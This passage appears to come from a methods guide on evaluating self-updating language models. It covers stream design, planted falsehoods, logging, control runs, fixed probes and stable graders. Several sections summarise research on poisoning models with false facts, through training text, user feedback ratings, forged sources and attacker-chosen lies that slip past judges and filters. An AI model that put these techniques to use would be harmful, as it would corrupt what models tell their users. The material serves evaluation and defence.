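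The evaluator also has to decide how many of the surprising claims are true. The stream needs both true and false ones to test whether a model can distinguish them. If all of them were true, a model that accepted every claim would get a perfect score, and so would a model that rejected every claim if all of them were false.

### Making later items depend on earlier ones

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) examines how the relation between successive tasks affects a test of agents with memory. It compares "compositional" streams, designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee any such overlap. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning. The naive streams did little to distinguish memory designs, while the compositional streams separated them more clearly.

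A good memory is easier to tell from a poor one when more tasks in the stream reuse earlier work. Suppose a good memory raises the success rate on those tasks by 40 percentage points and a poor one raises it by 10. If only 5 tasks in 100 reuse earlier work, a model with the good memory solves on average 1.5 more tasks than one with the poor memory, a difference that chance could easily hide. If 60 tasks do, the difference is 18 tasks.

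Shu and colleagues also found that the naive streams often produced limited gains and could expose cases where memory made the agent worse, so unrelated tasks are still useful for detecting interference. Similarly, testing whether a false belief spreads requires later items that build on it, such as an article about a strike "outside Tessaly's head office" that doesn't name the city, leaving the model to infer it. Testing whether unrelated learning makes the model forget old facts requires items that have nothing to do with those facts.

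### Measuring what experience adds

Even with a good stream, a rising score can mislead if the later questions happen to be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its accumulated experience, and in the other it starts afresh for each item. The gain on item t is

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(fresh start)

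where r is the reward, the score for that item. Whatever makes the item easy or hard affects both terms, so the difference isolates the effect of experience.

In one of the benchmark's six domains, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries without experience but 3 with it, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.8 and the gain is 0.6. Halfway through, the database changes to have renamed tables and reformatted columns, which makes some of what the system has learned false. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

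To compare domains, the researchers divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (average with experience − average fresh) / (maximum − average fresh)

On a scale with a maximum of 1, a system that goes from 0.50 to 0.60 achieves 20% of its possible gain, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.55 achieves 36%, although its final score is lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history left in its context, achieved the best result in the study, 25.4%. ACE, a dedicated memory system running on GPT-5.4, achieved 8.6% at about twice the cost. All the systems kept their experience in text, so the study did not cover learning in the weights. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists 301 items in total, and the longest sequence has 120.

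A large gain can also come from a poor baseline. In the database domain, the reward from a fresh start often fell to zero, and this accounted for much of the gain.

For factual accuracy, the natural fresh start is the frozen release version. Suppose it answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly at release but only 640 at update 300, because 60 answers have gone out of date. The self-updating version now gets 680, so its gain is 40 even though it is 20 below its own starting score. Gain alone doesn't measure how much damage false claims did. Measuring that requires a control run, in which a copy of the model learns from a matched stream without the false claims. If the copy gets 710, the false claims lowered the score by 30.

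### Fixed streams and closed loops

In a fixed stream, the evaluator prepares every item in advance and gives all models the same ones. Differences between models then can't come from the material, and the evaluator can repeat the run with one component removed. WikiBigEdit uses a fixed stream. But a fixed stream can't reveal errors that depend on the model's own answers being fed back to it.

Another problem with recorded conversations is that they contain a different assistant's replies. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMemGym* that such recordings fail to capture the consequences of the tested assistant's own choices. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that Tessaly is in Dublin, the user may correct it, or may believe it and repeat it the next day. In a recording, the user can do neither because their messages are already fixed.

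In a closed loop, the model's outputs and actions affect what it receives next. This matches deployment and is the only way to observe recycled errors as they form. It also makes models harder to compare, because they no longer learn from the same material. In the main setting of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so a weaker agent sees fewer tasks and has less to learn from. Small random differences early on can also make two runs of the same model diverge, so a closed loop needs more repeat runs than a fixed stream.

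AMemGym is a compromise that fixes the simulated user's profile, how the user's circumstances change over time, the questions and the correct answers. It also fixes the opening message of each session, which conveys the facts the assistant needs. A language model then plays the user, and the conversation develops freely. Cheng and colleagues had people check whether the facts stayed intact. The annotators gave the opening messages an average score of 99.1% for conveying the intended information and found the simulated users consistent with their assigned circumstances in 99.2% of 748 checks.

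*EvalMem* (2026) uses a similar design with a list of facts that each session must reveal. It asks its test questions through a read-only channel, so nothing from the test enters the memory. Every test of a self-updating model needs this precaution. If the model learns by updating its weights, the evaluator can question a saved copy and then discard it.

Evaluators should ideally run a fixed stream first, to measure absorbed errors and forgetting under controlled conditions, and then a closed loop with the same underlying facts. If the loss is larger in the closed loop, the model's own output is a likely cause, but evaluators should first check whether the loop delivered different claims.

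### What to log

The log needs an entry for every item in the stream. Here is an example for the article that reports Tessaly's move:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Item 1,207, about fact 88 (Tessaly's head office) |
| Truth label | True from 14 March; previous answer "Leeds" |
| Date | 16 March |
| Source | Real news report, reworded |
| Accepted | Yes |
| Update | 61 |

The truth label needs dates because the same sentence can be false in February and true in April. "Accepted" means that the system let the item into its training data or memory, even if the model's answers don't reflect it. The log should also include rejected items, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether a falsehood reached the model without changing its answers or was filtered out first. The evaluator should also save the exact text of each item and keep the log where the model can't read it.

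When a system with a stored memory replaces an earlier note with a later one, the log should keep both. *MRFoundry* (2026), which describes AI agents for magnetic resonance imaging research, offers a model. When new evidence contradicts a stored lesson, the agents can narrow or replace it, but the original record remains. The system also keeps the inputs, software versions, commands and failed attempts from each run.

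Suppose the model starts answering "Dublin" at update 150. The evaluator searches the log for accepted items that connect Tessaly with Dublin. Any such items are the likely sources of the error. If there are none, the model did not absorb the error from the stream, and the evaluator has to consider forgetting, related facts or the model's own output as the cause.

### An example stream of 300 updates

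Suppose the product learns from 20 short articles per update. A test of 300 updates then needs 6,000 articles, which might consist of the following:

| Type of article | Per update | Total | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a real change | 4 | 1,200 | 400 |
| States an invented fact about an invented subject | 3 | 900 | 300 |
| Repeats a fact the model already answers correctly | 5 | 1,500 | 500 |
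| Contains none of the facts under test | 7 | 2,100 | none |
| Makes a false claim | 1 | 300 | 100 |

Each fact appears in three differently worded articles, spaced several updates apart. For half the facts, true and false alike, the third article relies on the claim without stating it in full. The real changes stay in date order, and the evaluator shuffles everything else. Checking 400 real changes by hand takes about 33 hours at five minutes each.

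Every update has the same composition, so if the model makes more new errors in the last hundred updates than in the first hundred, a change in composition can't be the reason. Real news is less regular, so a second version of the stream could deliver the same articles in bursts.

At one update every five hours, the stream represents about two months of deployment. A test should last at least 1/b updates, where b is the compounding rate, so this stream is long enough to look for rates of about 0.0033 or more. The evaluator makes three shuffled versions of the stream and runs each one twice, once unchanged and once as a control with true statements in place of the 300 false ones. If an update takes ten minutes, each run takes 50 hours, and all six take twelve and a half days on one machine.

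## Planting known falsehoods

The 300 false articles in the example stream are useful only if the evaluator can later tell which wrong answers came from them. A planted falsehood is a false claim that the evaluator deliberately adds to the stream, keeping a record of the true version. Because the evaluator chooses the wrong answer in advance, they can count how often the model gives that exact answer at every checkpoint.

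### What to record for each falsehood

Here is a possible record for the false claim about Tessaly's head office:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| True value | Leeds |
| False value | Dublin |
| Kind | Contradicts a fact the model knew at release |
| Plausibility | Belief margin of 2.48 at release |
| Dose | Three articles, each worded differently, from two outlets |
| Start | Update 40 |
| Correction | Two articles, from update 140 |

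The false value has to be specific. If the article only said that Tessaly had left Leeds, a model that later answered "Cardiff" might have absorbed the claim or just forgotten the city. Nothing else in the stream should connect Tessaly with Dublin. Even then, the model will sometimes give the planted answer by chance, and the control run measures how often that happens. If the model gives the planted answer to 43 of 100 questions and the control copy gives it to 3, the false articles account for about 40 of the 43.

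The control works best when the two streams differ only in the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matching copies on the true versions, keeping the number of statements, their positions and their templates the same. Such pairs are now easy to produce in bulk. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a language model to write about ten thousand false facts in 31 subject areas, each with a true counterpart.

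The evaluator also has to check that the claims are false and that the model doesn't already accept them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, wrote claims about things that don't exist, such as an extra member of a real pop group. They searched the web for each invented name and renamed or dropped any that turned out to be real. They then had a small model judge the claims without evidence and excluded those it accepted. For a self-updating model, the release version should be the one that judges the claims. This screening removes the most believable falsehoods, so the rest may be slightly harder to absorb than the errors the model will encounter in use.

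### Known facts, invented people and true updates

A falsehood about a fact the model knows has to displace an existing answer, while a falsehood about an invented person has no answer to displace and the model has nothing to check it against. A true report that a known fact has changed looks like the first kind of falsehood, because it also contradicts what the model learned earlier. If a test combines these three cases, its average result won't accurately describe any of them.

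*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) uses separate sets of lies about invented people and known facts. Each of 120 invented people has a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport, giving 600 facts that no model could have seen. The model reads 400 of these as true new facts. The other 200 become lies, each with the correct value replaced by a wrong one from the same list, so no lie contradicts a true claim elsewhere in the stream. Lies about known facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with false alternatives. The researchers tested 3,000 of these facts on their main model and kept the 2,443 for which it ranked the true answer above the false one. Some experiments add 100 true updates, which are known facts that have changed to CounterFact's alternative in the world of the experiment.

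The poison rate is the share of false claims in the stream, or in the part of it that a study specifies. Metales and Grabenheinrich divide the number of lies by the total number of lies and true new facts. With their 400 true new facts, a rate of 30% means 171 lies, and 50%, the highest rate they tried, means 400. The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. In the example stream of 6,000 articles, 5% of all articles are false, but the poison rate by this definition would be 25%, because only the 900 articles about invented subjects would count as true new facts.

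Each claim appears twice in shuffled order. The model reads the claims in chunks of 16 and trains a LoRA adapter on the ones it accepts, together with 32 claims it accepted earlier. At a 50% poison rate, this comes to 100 updates. The main model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers repeated the key comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### Learning what is surprising

Some continual-learning methods train mainly on text that the model finds surprising, since predictable text has little to teach it. The surprise of a claim is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its answer:

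s = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the text before it)

The learner in this experiment skips any claim with s below 1.0, which corresponds to an average probability of about 37% per token. If each city in the earlier Tessaly example is one token, the learner skips "Leeds", which has a surprise of 0.51, and trains on "Dublin", which has a surprise of 3.00. The learner nearly always trains on a lie about a known fact because the lie contradicts what the model predicts.

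Across all poison rates, the surprise-driven learner absorbed 99–100% of the false claims about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people, or 84–93% overall. It otherwise performed well, learning 80% of the new facts and keeping 93% of its old ones at a 30% poison rate. When a perfect judge screened each claim before training, those figures rose to 86% and 98%.

The rates for the two kinds of lie can't be compared directly. A lie about a known fact counts as absorbed if the model ranks the false answer above the true one. A lie about an invented person counts only if the false answer ranks first among all 12 to 18 values on its list, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The second test is harder to pass, so the gap between the two rates may partly reflect the scoring.

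The researchers also tested whether selecting claims by surprise caused the damage, or whether any training on a poisoned stream would have done the same. A control learner trained on randomly selected claims with the same budget absorbed 88.9% of the known-fact lies, compared with 99.5% for the surprise-driven learner in the same setting. So most of the damage comes from training on unchecked claims, and selecting by surprise adds about 11 percentage points.

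### Two ways to count lies

Metales and Grabenheinrich use two measures of poisoning:

lies absorbed = (distinct lies the model asserts after learning) / (distinct lies in the stream)

lies per 1,000 learned claims = 1,000 × (times it trained on a lie) / (times it trained on any claim)

The first measure describes the finished model and includes planted falsehoods that the learner never selected for training. The second covers only the falsehoods that the learner did select, whether or not the finished model treats them as true.

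A filter can reduce the number of lies a learner absorbs without reducing the share of lies in its training data. Suppose a stream has 100 lies and 300 true claims. A learner that accepts everything trains on data that is 25% lies and might absorb nearly all 100. A learner that accepts a random tenth of the stream also trains on data that is 25% lies, but it can absorb only about 10. The second learner looks much safer if we count only absorbed lies, but it can't tell lies from truths and has also given up nine tenths of the true claims.

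The comparison with random selection shows the same pattern. The two learners took in 254 and 257 lies per 1,000 learned claims, close to the 25.5% share of lies in the stream. However, they absorbed different shares of the known-fact lies. An evaluator should report the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims, the share of known-fact lies absorbed, and the share of true claims learned.

### Rankings, free answers and reworded questions

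The figures so far come from ranking a fixed set of answers by probability, but users see only what the model writes. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore also let the model complete each prompt freely, and counted a lie as stated if the answer began with the false value. The surprise-driven learner stated 98% of the known-fact lies, close to the 99.5% from ranking. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, it stated 14%, compared with 17% from ranking. Before any learning, the model stated none of these lies.

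Rewording the questions made a much larger difference. The models gave the learned answer to only 39–41% of reworded questions about new facts. For known-fact lies, the figure ranged from 3% to 37% depending on the learner. Even a model that had learned almost every lie repeated only a minority of them when the question was reworded, because it had learned how a sentence ends more than the fact itself. Rewording had the same effect on true claims, so the drop is not evidence that the model treated the lies as less credible.

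Free answers are a poor way to check old knowledge because a correct reply can begin in many ways. Before learning, the model's free answers matched CounterFact's wording for only 21% of the facts it ranked correctly. Ranking is better for detecting small changes, and free-answer and reworded questions show how many of those changes a user would see.

### Why regression tests did not filter lies

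Developers often run a regression test after an update. They check that the model still answers old questions correctly and undo the update if it doesn't. Metales and Grabenheinrich built one as their main safety check and report that it failed.

The test used 200 known facts unrelated to the claims in the stream. After each chunk, it measured how far the belief margins on these facts had fallen since release. It kept scoring facts until the evidence was strong enough to decide whether the chunk had done harm. If the test found harm, the program restored the version of the model from before the chunk.

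Margins also change during harmless learning, so the researchers first calibrated the test on streams without lies. The average margin change per chunk ranged from a gain of 0.72 to a loss of 0.78 per token, even though the model kept 97–98% of its old facts. They set the normal loss at 0.446, the 95th percentile of these changes, and tested for a further loss of 0.203, the standard deviation of the changes.

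They then ran the test at a 30% poison rate behind simulated judges of different accuracy.

| Judge accuracy | Chunks undone per run | Lies among learned claims, with test | Without test | New facts learned, with test | Without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 46% | 60% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 10.2% | 9.8% | 63% | 71% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 79% | 80% |

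The test reduced the number of lies the model absorbed, but only by reducing learning in general, so the share of lies among the claims it learned hardly changed. With the 70% judge, lies absorbed fell from 31% to 20%, a drop of about a third, while new facts learned fell by two fifths. A lower learning rate would have had much the same effect. An earlier version without the calibration was worse. It undid more than half the chunks even when the stream contained no lies, and roughly halved learning.

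A falsehood about one fact barely changes the model's answers about unrelated facts, and the test contained only unrelated facts. When something did go wrong, the test did not show which of the 16 claims was responsible, so the program discarded the true ones too. A test built from facts close to each incoming claim might work better, but the researchers didn't try one.

General benchmarks are just as insensitive to planted falsehoods, so an evaluator has to ask about the falsehoods directly. Tian and Rizoiu taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capitals and tested it on MMLU. Its score fell by 4.39 percentage points, but the score of a copy trained on true capitals fell by only 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance.

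### True updates that look like lies

Another way to filter a stream is to hold back claims that contradict what the model already believes. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured the contradiction as a gap:

g = (surprise of the claim) − (surprise of the model's own answer)

Both terms come from the release version. The filter holds back a claim if g is 6 or more, meaning the model assigns its own answer about 400 times the per-token probability it assigns the claim. For Tessaly, the gap between Dublin and Leeds is only 2.48, so this falsehood would pass.

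The filter looks very good on a stream without true updates. With no judge, it cut the share of known-fact lies the model absorbed from 99–100% to 24%. But when the stream contains true updates, the filter also keeps the model from learning many of them. Behind a 90% accurate judge, the model learned 90% of the updates without the filter and 24% with it.

The researchers measure how well the gap separates two groups of claims by the probability that a random member of one group has a larger gap than a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For known-fact lies against true new facts, the probability was between 0.78 and 0.83 across the three models. It was 0.49 for lies about invented people and 0.53 for known-fact lies against true updates. The gap detects claims that contradict the model's beliefs, and a true update contradicts them as much as a known-fact lie does.

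Two real judges, the language models phi4 and Llama 3.2, had a similar bias when asked to approve or reject about 3,300 claims each. Some claims came with a source sentence, and the models were told that any such source was correct.

| Claims judged | Approved by Llama 3.2 | Approved by phi4 |
|---|---|---|
| True updates, source given | 40% | 30% |
| True updates, no source | 1% | 4% |
| New facts, source given | 65% | 99% |
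| New facts, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Known-fact lies | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Invented-person lies | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Both judges rejected most true updates even when given the source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged a stream without updates, was equally strict. It kept out nearly all falsehoods, but the model being updated learned only 51% of the new facts because Gemini rejected almost everything that lacked a source.

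Accepting any held-back claim that a trusted source confirmed raised the share of updates learned from 24% to 62% when half the claims had sources. The learner also took in fewer lies, 24 per 1,000 claims compared with 44 for the judge alone. These gains depend on the sources being honest. When the researchers planted matching sources for 30% of the known-fact lies, the learner took in 65 lies per 1,000 claims, more than the 41 for the judge alone in the same runs.

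An attacker who can query the model can also choose lies with a gap below 6. Only 23% of the known-fact lies qualified, but each of those was 4.4 times as likely to get past both the judge and the filter. Lies picked at random will therefore understate the risk from a deliberate attack. If the product faces that risk, the evaluator should add some lies with a false source and some chosen for their low gap on the release version.

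### Falsehoods planted through feedback

False claims can also enter through ratings. Many developers tune their models on users' approval or disapproval of answers, and researchers had generally expected this to affect tone and style more than facts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant a false fact by getting the model to state it and rating the answer highly. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples described an invented animal called a wag. The model's rate of picking the falsehood on multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on how the researchers worded the requests. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

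When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model went back to its original answers. It began to state the falsehoods only when they used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, and even then it did so in just 16% of answers. The gap between multiple-choice and open answers is much bigger than the gap between ranked and free answers in the surprise experiment, where the model trained directly on the false sentences. An evaluator relying on multiple choice here would have greatly overstated how often users would see the falsehoods.

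In an experiment with false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred poisoned examples were enough for a clear effect, even after the researchers diluted them with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no poisoned examples. A poison rate of 1% would not show this by itself, so a log should also record how many times each falsehood appears.

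### Plausibility and dose

Yu and colleagues tested how the plausibility of a false claim affects whether AI agents accept it. They sorted 540 false claims into four levels of plausibility and gave each claim to a small network of agents. One agent promoted the claim, and five others exchanged messages, searched a simulated web and kept notes. The agents' weights did not change, so the results are about systems that update a stored memory. The table gives averages for four Qwen models after ten rounds.

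| Plausibility | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible, such as a new band member | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Unusual but feasible | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible but coherent | 0.4% | 83.9% |
| Impossible by definition, rule or physical law | 0.0% | 82.4% |

Models accepted less plausible claims less often, but the model and the subject mattered more. Average acceptance over all claims ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Among the Qwen models, it was 98.1% for claims about commerce and 72.4% for claims about mathematics. Evaluators should therefore spread the claims at each level of plausibility across subjects. If the impossible claims were mostly mathematical, the effect of the subject would look like an effect of plausibility.

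Plausibility also affects how many documents it takes to make a model believe a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The model usually came to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, took more documents than plausible ones, and the model was easier to argue out of them afterwards.

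They compared two ways to predict which of 24 falsehoods would take hold. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this fairly poorly. The log-probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted it much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The record above therefore uses the belief margin at release instead of a verbal rating.

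The right dose depends on how the model learns. In the surprise experiment, two appearances of a short sentence were enough, because the learner trained directly on the words of the false answer and could repeat accepted claims in later updates. The feedback experiment required hundreds of ratings, and Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents before a much larger model applied the falsehood in open-ended answers. These numbers don't carry over to other products, so the evaluator has to try several doses on the system under test.

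Copies of a falsehood can also make a model more likely to accept it, even though they add no independent evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. It then tested model judges, including phi4, on lies about invented people. Phi4 accepted 21% of the lies when it saw one report, 62% when it saw three identical reports from one outlet, and 90% when the three came from different outlets. Telling phi4 that the reports all came from a single wire story made no significant difference.

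Repetition seems to matter less once a claim has been accepted. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues compared a learner that trained on every copy of a claim with one that trained only on the first report of each claim. The first learner absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people and the second 83%, a difference small enough to be chance. A log that records the dose as "three articles" should therefore also give the number of outlets, the number of different wordings, and how many of the articles the system accepted.

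The example stream has 100 falsehoods, each planted in three articles. The evaluator could instead plant a third of the falsehoods in one article each, a third in three and a third in five, which keeps the total at about 300 articles. With only about 33 falsehoods in each group, an absorption rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But the plan already includes three shuffled versions of the stream, so the evaluator can rotate the article counts among the groups from one version to the next, then compare the results for each falsehood at all three counts.

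### Adding corrections

The evaluator should later correct some of the planted falsehoods to measure how often the model drops an error it has absorbed. Ending the supply of false claims may have little effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the agent promoting a claim after five rounds, acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the next five. The false articles were still on the simulated web, and the other agents still had their notes. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

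Damage may also remain after a model's answers have been corrected. Tian and Rizoiu replaced true capitals with false ones in a model's training text, then trained it on the true ones again. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. They also tested it with a game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Copies that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. The damage was much less severe in another experiment, where the false statements had stood beside the true ones instead of replacing them, and the corrected models still scored 82.7%.

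In the example stream, the evaluator could correct a random half of the falsehoods. The correcting articles would replace some of the 2,100 unrelated ones. Falsehoods that start in the last third of the run are poor candidates for correction because too few updates remain to see whether the correction lasts.

### Are planted lies like natural misinformation?

A common objection to these experiments is that real misinformation usually comes as a story with some true details, slanted to promote a cause, and rarely as one wrong word in a short sentence.

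Tian and Rizoiu provide the best evidence that the difference matters. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on these posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the figure 183, so an evaluator who searched for that number would have missed the other 8.

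They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false accounts of arrests in 58.3% of answers even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the wrong number but the correct legal wording never led to such accounts. A natural falsehood may therefore need several entries in the log, one for each claim that a model could learn without the others.

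Models could absorb planted falsehoods more or less easily than natural ones. Falsehoods planted as bare sentences are probably easier to absorb, because the model trains on the false answer itself instead of on a long article that mentions it once. But the false values in the surprise experiment are unrelated to one another, whereas a real rumor is consistent across articles, and this difference could make the planted values harder to absorb. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that consistent misinformation can be harder for models to filter out than varied errors.

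Planting claims in real text makes the test less artificial. Metales and colleagues inserted theirs into 15,084 real news articles, using the copying patterns of real outlets. phi4 accepted the claims about as often as in their simulated stream, although the judge saw only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name. The researchers note that a stream of naturally occurring claims still needs testing.

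An evaluator can answer part of the objection by auditing natural errors. Newspaper corrections and reversed Wikidata entries are convenient sources because they give both the false and the true value, though they cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. The evaluator then compares how often the model absorbs these errors with how often it absorbs planted ones of similar plausibility. Natural errors will have appeared different numbers of times, so it helps to vary how often the planted falsehoods appear and compare each natural error with planted ones that appeared equally often.

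Suppose the model absorbs 45 of 100 planted falsehoods (45%) and 15 of 50 natural errors (30%) at the same dose. With so few natural errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points, so the model might absorb both kinds equally easily. If it absorbed 30 of 100 natural errors instead, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 28 points. The evaluator could then conclude that the planted falsehoods overstate how readily this model absorbs natural errors, at least the kind that people notice and correct.

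## Tracking beliefs against a held-out reference

A figure such as "45 of 100 falsehoods absorbed" comes from asking the model questions, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the stream, such as a reworded question, a different program for marking the answers, or the model learning from the test itself. The questions and the marking program therefore have to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, and the test has to be kept out of the model's updates.

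### Building the reference key

The reference key is the dated list of correct answers to the probes. It should cover four groups of facts, because a wrong answer means something different in each. For the example stream of 300 updates, the key could contain 1,800 probes:

| Group | Probes | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known at release and repeated in the stream | 500 | The model lost the fact despite reminders |
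| Taught during the run (400 real changes, 300 invented facts) | 700 | The model never learned the fact, or learned and lost it |
| Targets of planted falsehoods | 100 | The model absorbed the falsehood, if it gives the planted answer |
| Untouched: known at release and absent from the stream | 500 | Unrelated updates did the damage |

Each answer in the key needs dates, like the truth labels in the log. The key should also record the update at which the model first reads about each change. In the log's example, Tessaly moves its head office from Leeds to Manchester on 14 March, and the article about it arrives on 16 March. A checkpoint from 15 March that answers "Leeds" is wrong about the world but consistent with everything the model has read, so the evaluator should score it against both. Some probes should also name a date. The answer to "Where was Tessaly's head office on 1 February?"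 will always be Leeds, so a change in the world can't explain why a model stops giving it.

Mistakes in the key can look like mistakes in the model. If the model starts with the same wrong city as the key and later learns the right one, its score falls. The evaluator should check each answer in the key against two independent sources, and recheck any probe on which several checkpoints agree with each other but not with the key.

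The way the evaluator chooses the known facts can also create a false decline. Suppose the evaluator picks 1,000 facts because the release version got each one right once, and 50 of those answers were lucky guesses. The score will probably drop at the next checkpoint whatever the stream contains. It is safer to choose the facts with one set of question wordings and measure the starting score with another.

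### Wording the probes and keeping them out of the stream

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) asked about each fact in ten formats, including a plain question, a sentence to complete, a true-or-false statement and a request for structured data. In their hockey example, before any training on false statements, the model correctly answered "puck" to the plain question. But it answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the object that players hit, and "hockey stick" to a multiple-choice question that didn't offer that option. These errors reflect trouble following instructions more than ignorance of hockey. The evaluator should therefore test every format on the release version and drop those that the model can't handle.

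Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the correct answer stays the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and reworded each about 20 times on average, using a second model to discard any version that changed the correct answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 81.2% of the MMLU questions right in their original wording. It got 97.0% right in at least one wording but only 23.4% right in all of them. Requiring a correct answer in every wording is a harsh test, because the score can only fall as more wordings are added. Rewording also changed answers that the models had been confident about.

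A self-updating model tested with different wordings at each checkpoint would seem to gain and lose facts constantly. A reasonable plan is to write five wordings for each probe, use the same five at every checkpoint, and score the share the model answers correctly.

The model must never learn from the probes. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) excludes test questions, answers, supporting evidence and source conversations from its training material. For a self-updating model, that rule suits facts the update stream doesn't cover, but when the stream is meant to teach a fact, it has to include the evidence and leave out only the probe.

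Searching the stream for exact matches misses facts stated in other words. Sutradhar and Roger therefore screened their test facts by both identifier and similarity. To measure similarity, a program turns each sentence into a vector and compares the vectors, with a score of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The two researchers excluded any test fact that scored above 0.85 against a training fact. The right threshold depends on the program, so the evaluator should read some of the pairs just below it.

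### Freezing the model during a test

With five wordings each, 1,800 probes make 9,000 questions per checkpoint. If the evaluator tests every 20 updates, the model processes only 400 articles between tests. A product that learns from its conversations would learn far more from the test questions than from the articles.

The evaluator should therefore freeze the saved copy before testing it. When *EvoDisco* (2026) evaluates an agent's memory on new tasks, the agent can retrieve its notes but can't write or reorganise them. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) also makes its evaluation read-only. *ManimAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for visual education, saves the memory at four sizes during a run and gives each frozen copy the same fixed probes in a separate run, so the results don't depend on which tasks the agent was doing at the time.

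Each question should start a new conversation with the same settings, because a model can pick up information within a conversation even when its weights and notes are frozen. If one question mentions Tessaly's office in Leeds, the next may be easier to answer.

When a product changes both its weights and its notes, the evaluator may want to know which one caused a wrong answer. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compares memory systems by passing what each retrieves to the same reader model and scoring the answers with the same program. An evaluator can likewise give the notes from successive checkpoints to the release version of the model. If it wrongly answers "Dublin" when given the notes from update 200, those notes are enough to cause the error.

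### Keeping the grader fixed

A short program can grade an answer such as "Leeds" by comparing it with a list of accepted spellings. Longer answers usually need a language model as the grader, and the grader's developer may replace it during the run. If the new version rejects 3% of the correct answers that the old one accepted, a tested model with 700 correct answers will appear to lose 21 of them at once.

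*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three graders scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed test set, but on the larger pool the difference was small enough to be chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score as its older version, but wrote a different explanation for each.

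They recommend recalibrating if all the scores move together, regrading everything if the order of the items changes, and not using the new grader if it no longer distinguishes good items from bad. About 200 test calls were enough to tell which had happened. The same Mistral update caused no collapse on code reviews, so evaluators have to run the check on the kind of material they grade.

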